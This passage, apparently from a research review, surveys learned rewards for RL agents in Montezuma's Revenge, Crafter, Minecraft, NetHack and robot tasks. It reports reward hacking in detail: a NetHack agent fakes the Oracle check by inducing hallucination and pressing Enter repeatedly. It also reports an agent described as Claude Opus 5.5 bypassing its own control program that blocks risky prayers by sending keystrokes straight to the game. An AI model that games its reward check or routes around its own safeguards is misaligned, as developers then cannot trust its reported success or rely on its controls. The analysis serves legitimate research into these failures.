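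| Game | DEIR alone | Best combination with BiMI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.174 | 0.279 | +60% |
| Minigrid | 55.5 | 57.7 | +4% |
| Crafter | 19.7 | 13.1 | −34% |

The gain in Minigrid is about the size of the spread, so BiMI may have added nothing there. The gain in Montezuma's Revenge is more convincing. The top score of 0.279 has a spread of 0.078, but the Pixl2R combination scored 0.267 with a spread of only 0.016. Without the bonus, BiMI scored below DEIR alone in every game.

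How much progress the Montezuma's Revenge scores represent depends on their scale. If they are percentages, as in the other two games, 0.279 is equivalent to always completing about five of the 97 instructions, and 0.174 to just over three. If they are fractions of 1, the equivalents are about 34 and 22. On either scale, the agent is far from completing all the instructions.

Huang and colleagues presented the work at a 2025 workshop on planning and reinforcement learning. In one version of the paper, they acknowledge that their very sparse tasks may exaggerate the harm from false positives, and that rewarding partly correct behaviour can sometimes help exploration. They recommend keeping such rewards low.

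### Why BiMI failed in Crafter

Huang and colleagues attribute BiMI's poor results in Crafter to actions the player must repeat. The player gets thirsty again after drinking, so a good agent drinks many times in an episode. BiMI rewards drinking once and then treats later matches as evidence that the instruction is matched too easily. If drinking accounts for 60% of all matches, that single reward falls from 1 to 0.4, even if every match is correct.

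The discount seems to have lowered the scores. With the one-time reward alone, Pixl2R's score rose from 9.40 to 10.7, but adding the discount reduced it to 7.95. Similarly, ELLM-'s score rose from 10.8 to 11.1, then fell to 9.42. A developer could avoid this drop by discounting only matches that the game's internal information shows to be false, but with that information they would have little need for the network.

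Repeated actions do not explain the larger gap between any of these agents and plain PPO, which scored 16.8. Agents trained on the original Pixl2R reward scored 9.40 without a discount. Huang and colleagues found that the fixed list of instructions itself limited the agents' performance. It contained one order of steps towards the diamond and nothing about events such as a zombie attack. An agent that follows the next instruction while a zombie hits it may be doing exactly what the reward model rewards, and stricter matching cannot make up for necessary actions that the list omits.

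Crafter's own rewards are also more frequent than those in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. Plain PPO scores 16.8, about ten times what Hafner reported for random play, so the instructions had less room to improve the agent and could disrupt more of what it learned without them.

### Using a larger network

A higher threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, whereas a more accurate network can reduce both. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, tested whether larger CLIP models give better rewards and whether better rewards produce better agents.

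Their method does not apply a threshold to the similarity score directly. It first compares the goal with other goals for the same picture. Let s(l) be the cosine similarity between the picture and goal l. The probability assigned to the goal is

p(l) = exp(s(l)/T) / Σ exp(s(l′)/T),

where the sum runs over the goal and a fixed set of alternatives, and T is a setting called the temperature, which controls how much small differences count. The agent receives a reward of 1 if p(l) is above a threshold β, and 0 otherwise.

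Suppose the goal is to lift a mug, the two alternatives involve other objects, and T = 0.01. In one picture, the goal scores 0.30 and the alternatives score 0.27 and 0.22, so the formula gives the goal a probability of about 0.95. In another picture, the goal scores 0.31, but the alternatives score 0.33 and 0.22, so the goal's probability is only 0.12. A similarity threshold of 0.30 would reward both pictures, whereas a probability threshold of β = 0.9 rewards only the first.

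The comparison helps only if the alternatives describe the likely mistakes. In a picture of the agent's hand next to a mug on the table, "lift the mug" might score 0.29, while the goals for other objects might score 0.22 and 0.21. The formula gives "lift the mug" a probability above 0.99, although the mug has not moved. Adding "a mug on a table" to the alternatives might prevent this false positive. Baumli and colleagues drew their alternatives from the goals the agent could achieve in the environment.

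Baumli and colleagues trained agents in two simulated environments. Playhouse is a home seen through the agent's eyes, where the agent has to find an object, lift it, or place it next to another. AndroidEnv is a phone on which the agent has to open a named app. Neither is a hard-exploration game like those discussed so far. The agents started with random policies and trained only on rewards from a frozen CLIP model. The true reward served only to evaluate the agents on goals that had not appeared in training.

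To test the effect of size, Baumli and colleagues compared models with between 200 million and 1.4 billion parameters in Playhouse. They first measured precision and recall on a fixed set of recorded play at different values of β. The larger models had better precision–recall curves, and agents trained on their rewards earned higher true returns on the evaluation goals. The paper shows these results as curves rather than tables. Some of the models also differed in architecture, so size may not account for all of the improvement.

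In AndroidEnv, agents trained with the goal worded as "Screenshot of [app] on Android" did better than agents trained with "Open [app]". The proposed explanation is that CLIP learned from captions, which usually describe what a picture shows rather than what someone should do. Rewording the goal can therefore make a reward more accurate without changing the network.

The learned reward was higher than the true reward throughout, so CLIP made mistakes. But the true reward rose along with it, and Baumli and colleagues saw no reward hacking within their training budget. This differs from what Ibarz and colleagues found with their frozen models in Atari. One likely reason is that episodes in Baumli and colleagues' experiments end as soon as the model gives a reward, so the agent cannot earn more by repeating a near miss.

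Ending the episode does not remove the incentive to take a shortcut. Suppose the agent can trigger a false reward after 20 steps and reach the true goal after 60. With a discount factor of 0.99, the false reward is worth 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82 and the true one 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55, so the agent would get a higher return from the false reward. BiMI creates the same incentive for any one instruction because it gives the reward only once. Both methods still need a reward model that makes few errors in places the agent can easily reach.

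### Accuracy and success in Minecraft

More recent experiments measured both the accuracy of the reward source and the agent's true success in a game. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-AR3L*, trained agents on four tasks in Minecraft, a 3D building and survival game. They compared CLIP, MineCLIP (a version of CLIP fine-tuned on Minecraft videos), and Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose Google model that can compare pictures.

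For each task, every model was tested on 100 pairs of screenshots to see how often it picked the one closer to the goal. Guessing would be right half the time. The similarity scores from CLIP and MineCLIP then served as rewards, while Gemini's choices were used to train separate reward models, much as human preferences were in Atari. An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, uses these choices to train a network that scores single screenshots. VLM-AR3L adds a second network that compares the current screen with an earlier one.

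Each cell gives the accuracy on pairs of screenshots, followed by the agent's success rate with its standard error:

| Source of reward | Fight a spider | Milk a cow | Shear a sheep | Hunt a cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50%; 59 ± 16% | 62%; 37 ± 0% | 64%; 40 ± 16% | 59%; 2 ± 2% |
| MineCLIP | 45%; 11 ± 9% | 56%; 31 ± 9% | 55%; 20 ± 0% | 39%; 9 ± 8% |
| Gemini with RL-VLM-F | 82%; 53 ± 36% | 78%; 50 ± 32% | 80%; 47 ± 38% | 76%; 29 ± 22% |
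| Gemini with VLM-AR3L | 82%; 85 ± 5% | 78%; 95 ± 0% | 80%; 70 ± 10% | 76%; 52 ± 2% |
| True reward at the end only | 84 ± 10% | 37 ± 1% | 47 ± 9% | 15 ± 13% |

Gemini was the most accurate of the three on every task, and agents trained with VLM-AR3L were the most successful among those using learned rewards. But accuracy alone does not predict success. On the spider task, CLIP did no better than guessing, yet agents trained with it won about as often as those trained with RL-VLM-F on Gemini's much better labels. Each method had only three runs, and the results varied too much to rank CLIP against RL-VLM-F.

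The two Gemini rows are more informative because both methods used the same model to label pairs. RL-VLM-F succeeded at milking a cow 50% of the time and VLM-AR3L 95%, so how a developer turns labels into rewards can matter as much as the labels. Chen and colleagues also varied the labelling model while keeping the rest of VLM-AR3L the same, and found that agents generally performed better when the labels were more accurate.

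VLM-AR3L's second network is strict in a different way from BiMI. It compares the current screen with the one from 16 steps earlier, then repeats the comparison with the screens swapped. The network gives the agent +1 if both comparisons favour the current screen, −1 if both favour the earlier one, and 0 if they disagree or the network is unsure. Performance fell when Chen and colleagues removed the check for agreement. The negative reward can also penalise the agent for undoing its progress, which neither CLIP's similarity score nor BiMI is designed to do.

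The comparison network's reward differs from potential-based shaping. Chen and colleagues tested the network in a small environment where the task is to keep moving clockwise around a ring, and the agent learned to do so. Potential-based rewards could not have taught this because, without discounting, they sum to zero around a loop. However, a reward that can teach an agent to circle could also encourage useless circling if the network mistakes it for progress.

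The Minecraft results may understate reward hacking because the success rates come from the best checkpoint of each run. If an agent learned the task and later abandoned it for a false reward, its best checkpoint would still have a high success rate. The tasks are also easier to explore than Montezuma's Revenge. On the spider task, for example, agents that received only the true reward at the end of each episode succeeded 84% of the time.

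The training method can change how useful a reward appears. *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (2023) found that improved versions of MineCLIP did not significantly improve results on four easy tasks, including milking a cow and fighting a spider, because the original reward already worked about as well as possible there. But in Chen and colleagues' experiments, agents trained on MineCLIP's reward beat the spider only 11% of the time. Those experiments left out self-imitation learning, a step in the original MineCLIP experiments in which the agent also trains on its own best past attempts.

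## A language model's preferences and the false oracle in NetHack

NetHack reports many events in words, so a developer can have a language model judge play without a captioner or an image network. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained agents on rewards made from such judgements. These agents got further into the game than agents with a standard exploration bonus, but on the hardest task they learned to collect the reward by making their character hallucinate the goal.

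### A dungeon with distant rewards

In NetHack, a hero explores a dungeon of more than 50 levels to find the Amulet of Yendor and carry it back to the surface. The game generates a new dungeon every time, and a hero who dies has to start over. The screen is a grid of symbols, with @ for the hero and letters for most monsters. On 10% to 20% of screens the game also prints a message, such as "You kill the newt!"

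*The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) turned the game into a set of tasks for reinforcement learning, and Klissarov and colleagues used five of them. In the score task, the reward is the increase in the game's score, which changes fairly often. In the three staircase tasks, the agent gets a reward of 50 for entering dungeon level 2, 3 or 4, and nothing before that. In the oracle task, it gets 50 for reaching the Oracle, a character found between levels 5 and 9. The agent must first find several staircases, often by searching whole levels, and survive monsters that become more dangerous with depth. Before their work, no one had reported meaningful progress on the oracle task without human demonstrations.

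### From game messages to a reward

Motif works in three phases. In the first, a language model labels pairs of messages. To collect the messages, Klissarov and colleagues trained an existing NetHack agent on the game's score for a billion steps and saved 100 games after every 100 million steps, in ten separate runs. They drew 500,000 pairs from about ten million screens and gave the two messages in each pair to Llama 2, Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model. They prompted the model to recall what it knew about NetHack, analyse both messages and choose the better one, or neither. The prompt also included a hint to prefer agents that raise their score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going downstairs.

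The language model never saw the screen, and its reasons were not always sound. In one published example, it preferred a message about finding an upward staircase and an orc's helmet to one about bumping into rock, partly because a staircase suggested a way deeper into the dungeon, although a staircase up leads the other way. The choice was still defensible because a helmet is useful. But a reward model trained on many such choices could learn to reward staircases that lead up instead of down.

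In the second phase, a small network learns to predict the choices. It takes only the characters of a message m as input and outputs a number r(m). Training uses the same Bradley–Terry formula as the Atari experiments, with single messages instead of clips.

In the third phase, the network is frozen and the agent trains on its output. Klissarov and colleagues first rescale the output to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then compute the learned reward as

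r_int(m) = r(m) / N(m)³ if r(m) ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise,

where N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game and ε is the median of the network's outputs. The agent trains on a weighted sum of this reward and the game's own, or on the learned reward alone.

The threshold ε limits false rewards that come from the language model's mistakes. Half of the messages give no reward, so small errors in ranking dull or bad events cannot attract the agent to them. The threshold also removes penalties. Kicking the hero's kitten produces one of the lowest-scoring messages, but the agent gets 0 for it, the same as for bumping into stone. A threshold also cannot remove a mistake that scores highly. "It's a wall" was among the most highly rated messages, and Klissarov and colleagues noticed a general bias towards longer messages.

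Dividing by N(m)³ limits what the agent can earn by repetition. If a message is worth 1 the first time, it is worth 1/8 the second time and 1/27 the third. However often the agent repeats it, the total stays below

1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + 1/64 + … ≈ 1.20.

The frozen reward models in Atari had no such limit, so their agents could collect the reward for a near miss repeatedly. When Klissarov and colleagues removed the division, agents in the score task got stuck in loops. The language model favoured picking up and using armour and weapons, which is good strategy in NetHack, but the agent's action set did not allow it.

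### Gains in score and depth

Klissarov and colleagues found, averaging over ten runs, that agents trained only on the learned reward reached a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself, and that agents trained on both did better still. The agents trained on the score hurried downstairs because new levels bring points and gold. There they met monsters they were too weak to fight. The agents trained on the learned reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer.

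The game's score is also flawed because it encourages the hero to kill their starting pet. Doing so earns points and stops the pet from taking kills that the hero could score from. Agents trained on the score killed the pet in 99.4% of games, compared with 33.4% for agents trained on the learned reward, with a spread of 25 percentage points for the latter.

The learned reward depended partly on the score, because the messages came from agents trained on the score and the prompt listed ways to raise it. Two further tests suggest that the method didn't rely heavily on either. When the list was removed from the prompt, the agents still scored well, although lower than with it. When Klissarov and colleagues discarded every pair that included a screen from a game scoring above 700, performance fell only slightly. It collapsed when they cut the data to a few tens of thousands of pairs.

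On the easiest staircase task, Motif's agents learned faster than agents with the exploration bonus from random network distillation, but the agents with the bonus eventually succeeded more often. The other two tasks required reaching level 3 or level 4. Agents trained on the task reward never did so, with or without that bonus, while Motif's agents made substantial progress on both tasks. One reason may be that the reward model rewards events that tend to come before a discovery, such as "The door opens." The agent can then learn that opening doors is worthwhile without first reaching a distant staircase.

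### The hallucinated oracle

On the oracle task, agents trained on the sum of the learned reward and the task reward succeeded about 30% of the time, according to the environment's own check. D'Oro's post *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack* adds that agents trained on either reward alone never found the Oracle. When the researchers watched the successful games, they saw that the agent almost never went past the first level. It did the following:

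1. It stayed alive on the first level for thousands of steps, until a monster called a yellow mould appeared.
2. It killed the mould and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations.
3. The game then began to draw nearby monsters as random creatures from elsewhere in the dungeon.
4. The agent let a monster come close and did not attack it.
5. The monster's appearance kept changing until it looked like the Oracle, and the environment declared the task complete.

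A reader of D'Oro's post doubted the last step. NetHack has about 385 types of monster, so a creature would have to change its appearance about 137 times for a 30% chance of looking like the Oracle:

1 − (384/385)¹³⁷ ≈ 0.30.

A beginner's hero is unlikely to survive 137 turns beside a monster without fighting back. One of the paper's two lead authors looked into this and replied that the agent had found a way to avoid attack by pressing "Enter", which makes the hallucinated creatures change without any game time passing. The agent can stand beside the monster and keep pressing the key until the Oracle appears. With a chance of one in 385 per press, half of all attempts would succeed within 267 presses. The paper describes the agent as hoping to survive the encounter, which makes the trick sound riskier than it was.

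The paper and D'Oro's post both give a success rate of 30%, while Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) give 40% in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such anecdotes. The paper's figure is better supported because it comes from the published experiment. Either way, true success was close to zero, because an agent that stays on the first level cannot meet the Oracle, who is on the fifth level or below.

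### Where the false positive arose

The false positive came from the environment's handwritten success check, which looks for the Oracle's symbol in a cell near the agent. The check uses the symbols the game displays, which hallucination changes, rather than the game's record of which creature is there. Checking that record would have identified the monster correctly.

The language model did not make this mistake, because it compared messages before training began and never judged whether an agent had found the Oracle. Its preferences still contributed, since the agent learned from them to fight and to stay alive for thousands of steps. An agent trained on the task reward alone never received any reward, so it never learned these skills.

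The learned reward may also have encouraged one step of the trick directly. Two of the most highly rated messages are prompts to eat a corpse, one of a sewer rat and one of a rothe, a cow-like monster. NetHack shows these prompts when a player chooses to eat while standing on a corpse. An agent rewarded for them has a reason to try eating whatever it kills, which will eventually include a yellow mould. Klissarov and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that a reward of 1 for every message, without a language model, produced no meaningful progress on the oracle task, so seeing more messages of any kind was not enough.

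### Can two harmless rewards combine into a harmful one?

Klissarov and colleagues call the result "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards can each produce acceptable behaviour alone but unacceptable behaviour when an agent trains on their sum. In their experiments, the agent learned nothing from the task reward alone, played sensibly with the learned reward alone, and learned to hallucinate with both. D'Oro suspects that similar problems could affect chatbots, which developers often train on several rewards at once.

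However, the task reward was harmless only because the agent was too weak to collect it. The check would have accepted a hallucinated Oracle from the start of training. Shang and colleagues proved a similar result in a simpler setting, showing that a false reward does no harm if the policy almost never produces the behaviour that earns it. The learned reward made the agent capable enough to stumble on the behaviour that earned the false Oracle reward, but demonstrations or a better exploration method might have exposed the same flaw. D'Oro similarly describes the agent trained on the task reward as incompetent, and argues that the skills from the learned reward gave the combined agent more ways to exploit the check.

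Because of the weights on the two rewards, the language model's preference for ordinary good play also had almost no influence on whether the agent used the trick once it had found it. In the sparse tasks, Klissarov and colleagues multiplied the game's reward by 10 and the learned reward by 0.1. A false Oracle therefore earned the agent 50 × 10 = 500 before discounting, while a new message that scored one standard deviation above the average earned it 0.1. The agent would have needed 5,000 different messages like that to match one false Oracle.

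"Composition" is therefore a slightly misleading name, since one of the rewards was flawed all along. But the term does reflect a real difficulty in testing, because a developer who trained a separate agent on each reward and watched both play would have seen nothing wrong.

### A corrected task and a reworded prompt

Klissarov and colleagues repaired the check in a new task, "oracle-sober", where the agent succeeds only if it stands by the Oracle while not hallucinating. Agents trained on both rewards still succeeded, though less often than on the original task. The paper shows the success rate as a curve but doesn't give a number. Agents trained on the learned reward alone did slightly better than the baselines.

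This result supports Motif's claim to progress on the task, because the learned reward did help agents reach the real Oracle, though less often than the headline figure indicated. The researchers removed the false positive by changing only the check, leaving the language model's preferences as they were. They suggest that agents could succeed more often if the prompt named the task, because the Oracle is in only one of the dungeon's two branches and the agent currently has no reason to choose that branch.

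Another experiment kept the flawed check and changed the prompt. The new prompt called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions" and told the language model to summarize their obvious effects, comment on its uncertainty and say which message was more likely to show improvement. Although the two prompts mean nearly the same thing, agents trained with the new one went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle and did not use hallucination.

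The false reward was still available to these agents, so the wording seems to have affected which solution they found first. Changing the prompt changes some of the language model's choices, which changes the rewards for particular messages and therefore what the agent practises. The rewording might have made eating corpses less rewarding or stairs more rewarding. The experiment compared only two prompts, which differed in several ways, so it cannot show which difference mattered. The same rewording made no significant difference on the score task. An agent can raise its score in many ways but can satisfy the oracle check in very few, so a small shift in what it practises can decide which of those few it finds first.

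A developer could not rely on rewording as a defence, because the new prompt doesn't mention hallucination and nobody could have predicted its effect by reading it. The researchers had to look at the games to find the effect, since the success rate counts real and hallucinated Oracles alike.

The same problem affects a comparison of language models of different sizes. On the original oracle task, agents trained on the preferences of a 70-billion-parameter model succeeded much more consistently than agents trained on the preferences of 7- or 13-billion-parameter models. But the larger model's agents were mostly hallucinating, so their advantage may come from learning to hallucinate the Oracle more reliably. The level 3 staircase task gives clearer evidence, because hallucinating an Oracle doesn't help an agent reach a staircase. Larger models led to higher success there too.

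Deliberate changes to the prompt had large and mostly intended effects. Telling the language model to prefer agents that collect gold produced agents that collected 106% more of it, and a preference for combat produced 150% more kills. A preference for going downstairs increased descents by only 17%. As a side effect, the combat prompt raised the reward for "Really attack the little dog?", the question the game displays before the hero attacks a pet. This reward is correct under the prompt, which made no exception for pets, but few players would want it.

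### Learning the reward during play

Motif needs a large and varied collection of gameplay before training starts, and in NetHack, making that collection took a billion steps of training on the score. A developer may have no way to make such a collection for a game with only sparse rewards. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2025) removed this requirement with ONI, a system that learns the reward while the agent plays.

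In ONI, a language model runs on a separate machine and labels messages from the agent's current games. The agent does not wait for the labels. It plays about 30,000 steps per second, and the language model can keep up with no more than 0.04% of the screens, so the newest messages go first. Zheng and colleagues compared three ways of turning labels into rewards:

- **Retrieval:** the language model marks each message as helpful or unhelpful, and the program stores the answer in a table. A helpful message earns 1, and an unhelpful or unlabelled one earns 0.
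- **Classification:** a network learns to predict these labels, so it can also score messages that the language model has not seen. The reward is 1 if the predicted probability of "helpful" is above 0.5.
- **Ranking:** the language model compares pairs, as in Motif, and a network learns a score from the comparisons.

As in Motif, all three reduce the reward for messages that recur within a game. A run lasted two billion steps and took 19 to 20 hours, during which Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters labelled about 810,000 messages. Zheng and colleagues chose this small model after rerunning Motif with the 8-billion and 70-billion versions and finding no significant difference on the score and oracle tasks. The advantage of larger models that Klissarov and colleagues found with Llama 2 may therefore have disappeared in later models.

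Over five runs per method, agents with the classification reward matched Motif's on the score task and on the tasks of reaching levels 3 and 4. They did worse than Motif's on the oracle task, but much better than agents trained on the task reward alone, which failed all three sparse tasks. Ranking was no better than classification. Retrieval came close to classification, probably because the early game repeats a small number of messages. When Zheng and colleagues kept only one label in a hundred, retrieval did much worse on the oracle task, but classification did not.

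They also tested a simplified version of ELLM, the method that rewarded agents in Crafter when a caption resembled a suggested goal. Their version represents each sentence by its words, ignoring their order. It did nearly as well as ONI on the standard tasks, but it failed to distinguish "collect gold but do not kill monsters" from "kill monsters but do not collect gold". The goals share almost all their words, so the similarity scores were nearly the same, and the two agents played almost identically. An agent given the gold goal was thus rewarded for killing monsters, which the goal forbids. ONI's language model distinguished the goals, and its agents behaved differently.

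Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that agents can solve the oracle task by reward hacking. They include it "for completeness" because it is still a hard problem with a sparse reward. Their main results use the original task, so the success rates don't separate real Oracles from hallucinated ones. The gap between ONI and Motif on this task is hard to interpret, because a method could score lower if its agents hallucinated less often.

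Learning the reward during play would not by itself prevent the trick. In the Atari experiments, people who kept labelling could mark down a near miss once the agent began to repeat it. ONI's language model sees only one or two messages at a time and judges whether they describe something helpful. It does not see the course of a game and has no influence over the success check. According to Zheng and colleagues' 2024 version of the paper, the program never asks about the same message twice. If the language model wrongly labels a message helpful, the label stays for the rest of training, even if the agent starts to exploit it.

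### NetHack agents in 2026

NetHack remains far from solved. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models play it directly, without first training them on the game. They estimated progress from how deep the hero got and how much experience it gained, calibrating the estimate on human games. Models that chose single keystrokes averaged 0.69% progress, while those that could use a library of 78 hand-written skills, such as exploring a level or fighting a nearby monster, averaged 1.98%.

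GPT-5, the strongest of the 14, reached dungeon level 4 in 84% of games with the skills and in 3% when it chose keystrokes. These figures aren't directly comparable with Motif's, because Motif's agents learned from billions of steps of play and had no ready-made skills. But they show that a good language model with suitable tools can now routinely make the early descent, which was hard for Motif's baselines. Cupiał and colleagues also trained two smaller models by reinforcement learning, using the change in the game's score as the reward, though they noted that the score does not always reflect progress towards winning.

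*Agent Plasticity* (2026) studies how agents improve with experience and lets them write their own tools. In one early game, Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, dug down to level 11 with a beginner's hero and died with a score of 576. In a later game it scored 25,822. These two games are illustrations, not averages. The difference was partly due to prayer, which heals a hero in serious trouble but is dangerous at other times. In the early game, the agent bypassed its own control program, which refuses risky prayers, by sending keystrokes straight to the game. It then added a rule to pray only through the program, but later agents still sometimes bypassed the check and died while praying.

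## Vision-language models as judges of task completion

In the NetHack experiments, a handwritten program checked whether the agent had found the Oracle. A developer can instead use a vision-language model as the judge. The developer shows the model some frames from an episode, asks whether the agent completed the task, and turns the answer into the reward.

*MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a visual match unrelated to progress can raise a similarity score. A vision-language judge instead processes the frames and a question together and answers in words, so the question can state conditions, for example that the nut must sit on the peg and the gripper must have released it.

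The simplest judges output "1" for success and "0" for failure. Other judges give a grade, such as 1 to 5.

Large models are slow to run, so developers usually query a judge once, at the end of the episode. This makes the reward sparse again, but it also prevents the agent from collecting reward repeatedly for the same near miss within an episode, which the agents with frozen reward models did in Atari.

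### A judge that approved unfinished work

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) tested a judge on robot arms, mostly in simulation. The true reward in these tasks is as sparse as in hard-exploration games.

Their judge was the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, an openly available vision-language model. It received five frames spread evenly over the video so far. In one task, the robot had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. For this test, the judge gave a reward at every step. The agent first learned to imitate expert demonstrations, then trained by reinforcement learning on the judge's rewards alone. Over five runs, the judge's reward rose during training while true success stayed at zero.

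The judge tended to report success too early, for instance while the robot was still picking up the nut. On clips from three expert demonstrations, it marked 5.3% of those showing an unfinished task as successful, compared with 0.6% of those showing a finished one. The unfinished clips were therefore about nine times as likely to be rewarded. A robot that learned to put the nut on the peg would probably have received less reward than one that left the task unfinished.

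The judge correctly rejected 95% of unfinished clips, which is a false positive rate of 5%. The rate at which it approved real successes was just as important, because the agent responds to the difference between these two approval rates.

### Rewriting the question

Gumbsch and colleagues' remedy, Demo2Reward, keeps the judge's network as it is and rewrites the instruction it receives:

1. A person or a scripted controller demonstrates the task a few times, three times for each simulated task, and each moment receives a label of finished or unfinished.
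2. A program turns a demonstration of T steps into T clips. All start at the beginning, and each ends one step later than the one before.
3. The judge labels every clip using the current instruction.
4. A second vision-language model receives a labelled demonstration, the current instruction, its error rates and five clips that the judge got wrong. It writes a new instruction.
5. The program keeps the new instruction if it scores better, and repeats the last three steps 100 times.

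The score is

score = (share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips approved).

For the task of placing a can in a container, the original instruction scored 0.739 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.749. The final instruction scored 1 + 0.01 × 0.688 ≈ 1.007, close to the maximum of 1.01. With this weighting, approving every finished clip instead of none adds only 0.01 to the score, the same as lowering the false positive rate by one percentage point.

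An instruction that makes the judge answer "0" to everything scores 1.00, far above the original instruction's score on the can task. Once the search finds such an instruction, it rarely recovers. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore ran the search ten times for each task, using two sizes of model to write the instructions, and kept the best result.

Each cell in the table gives the rate before and after rewriting:

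| Task | Unfinished clips approved | Finished clips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Place a nut on a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |
| Place a can in its container | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Fit a square nut on a square peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

The new instructions removed all false positives, but in the last two tasks the judge also rejected more of the real successes. In the stick task, the judge initially approved nothing, so there were no false positives to remove.

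These rates come from the same demonstrations that the program used to choose the instructions, so they probably make the result look better than it is. The unfinished clips are also all early parts of successful attempts, so they don't show the failures of a robot that is still learning, which might leave the nut leaning against the peg.

Some of the rewritten instructions state the goal more exactly. For the can, the judge must check that it sits stably inside a compartment and that the gripper is motionless and no longer touching it. Others rely on coincidences in the demonstrations. For pushing a mug under a coffee machine, the instruction requires a small green dot near the spout, presumably a marker the simulator draws at the goal. For closing a box with its cover, two alternative instructions require the robot to lift the box off the table, which isn't part of the task.

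Gumbsch and colleagues trained policies with three different instructions for each of the mug and box tasks, and all reached similar success rates. A cue that coincides with success by chance does no harm as long as it continues to do so. The researchers acknowledge that the method could overfit if the scene looks different during training.

### Effects on the trained robots

In the main experiments, the judge gave a single reward at the end of each episode. Robots trained with the rewritten instructions did better than those trained with the originals on both the can and square nut tasks. On four other simulated tasks, success improved by up to 40%. Even training on the true reward peaked at only about 60% to 80% success in these tasks, and training on the judge's reward came close to that on the mug task.

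They also trained a real robot arm to put a lid on a pot, with three runs per method. After about 100 episodes, its success rate was 20% higher with the rewritten instruction than with the original, and about the same as with a hand-coded check of the arm's position.

The square nut is the most informative case because the policy improved even though the judge approved far fewer real successes. Suppose a robot finishes the task in 10% of episodes and the measured rates apply to its own attempts. With the original instruction, 3.3% of episodes earn a correct reward and 1.3% a false one, so more than a quarter of the rewards are false. With the new instruction, only 0.7% of episodes earn a reward, but every reward is correct. Fewer but more reliable rewards seem to have been more useful in this task.

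That trade could be much worse in a hard-exploration game. Gumbsch and colleagues' robots began with demonstrations that helped them reach the goal. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, an agent playing at random would get its first correct reward after about half a million steps on average if the judge recognised every success. If the judge recognised only 6.7% of successes, the average would rise to about 7.5 million steps.

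The robot tasks are also easier to judge than games in some ways. A simulated episode lasted 100 to 300 steps, and the last frame usually shows whether the robot succeeded. A game can last thousands of steps, and its final screen may not show whether the agent followed the instructions in the right order.

On the mug and box tasks, using the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL as the judge produced policies that were no better than those from the 8-billion version, and sometimes worse. Asking the judge to explain its answer, showing it the whole video or adding an example demonstration also made the policies worse. Gumbsch and colleagues suggest that longer inputs make the task harder for the model. Baumli and colleagues had found that larger CLIP models gave better rewards, so the benefit of size may not extend to generative judges.

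### Requiring a confident "yes"

A developer can also make a judge stricter without changing the question. The judge in *VLAW* is a smaller Qwen3-VL model, fine-tuned on real robot attempts with success labels. The researchers required a probability of "yes" above 0.8 because the judge's plain answers were too generous. On 40 attempts that people had labelled by hand, the plain answers were:

| True outcome | Judge answered yes | Judge answered no |
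|---|---|---|
| Success | 15 | 7 |
| Failure | 8 | 10 |

The judge's precision was 15/23 (65%) and its recall was 15/22 (68%). It approved 8 of the 18 failures, a false positive rate of 44%. It was right in 25 of 40 cases, only three more than if it had approved everything.

With the threshold of 0.8, the number of false positives dropped substantially, but such a threshold can also reject real successes to which the judge assigns a lower probability. BiMI's threshold is meant to accept about 90% of correct examples, whereas 0.8 has no such target. A model that assigns "yes" a probability of 0.8 also isn't necessarily right 80% of the time.

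Forty attempts are too few to measure a judge well. A standard 95% confidence interval for the precision above runs from about 45% to 81%, and for the false positive rate from about 25% to 66%. Even if a stricter judge approved none of the 18 failures, its actual false positive rate could be as high as 15%. In a task where the agent rarely succeeds, most of the rewards from a judge with that rate would be false.

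In *VLAW*, a video model generates 500 simulated attempts for each robot task, the judge selects those that look successful, and the robot's policy learns to imitate them together with real successes. This process runs only twice, so the policy also has less opportunity to exploit the judge's mistakes than a game agent would. A false positive still harms the policy, which then learns to imitate a failure.

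The imagined videos can also be wrong. When trained only on expert attempts, the video model showed success in 11 of 20 clips where the real robot had failed. After training on the robot's own attempts, including failures, it did so in 1 of 20. A judge could label every video from the first model correctly and still approve attempts that would fail in reality.

The full system raised the average success rate on five real tasks from 46.0% to 86.8%, while imitating only the real successes reached 75.2%. The gain comes from the imagined data as a whole. No experiment compared policies trained with and without the threshold, so the threshold's contribution to the success rate is unknown.

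### Grades instead of yes or no

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained judges that grade a robot's whole attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). A grade of 4 means the robot missed one minor requirement.

The choice of grades followed an experiment on three simulated tasks. One judge learned to predict success or failure, others learned to predict progress, and each was then used to train a robot. Robots learned nearly as fast from the progress judges as from the true reward, and much more slowly from the success judge. Partial credit helped here, although it had done harm in Montezuma's Revenge. One likely reason is that these robots started from a policy trained on demonstrations, so they weren't far from full success. They also received only one grade per attempt, so they could not collect partial credit repeatedly within it.

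A developer needs examples of both failure and success to train a judge, but most robot recordings show experts succeeding. Lee and colleagues made failures from successes by pairing a video with a different instruction, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut videos off before the task was finished. A model checked the new examples, and people verified those in the test set.

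The measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error,

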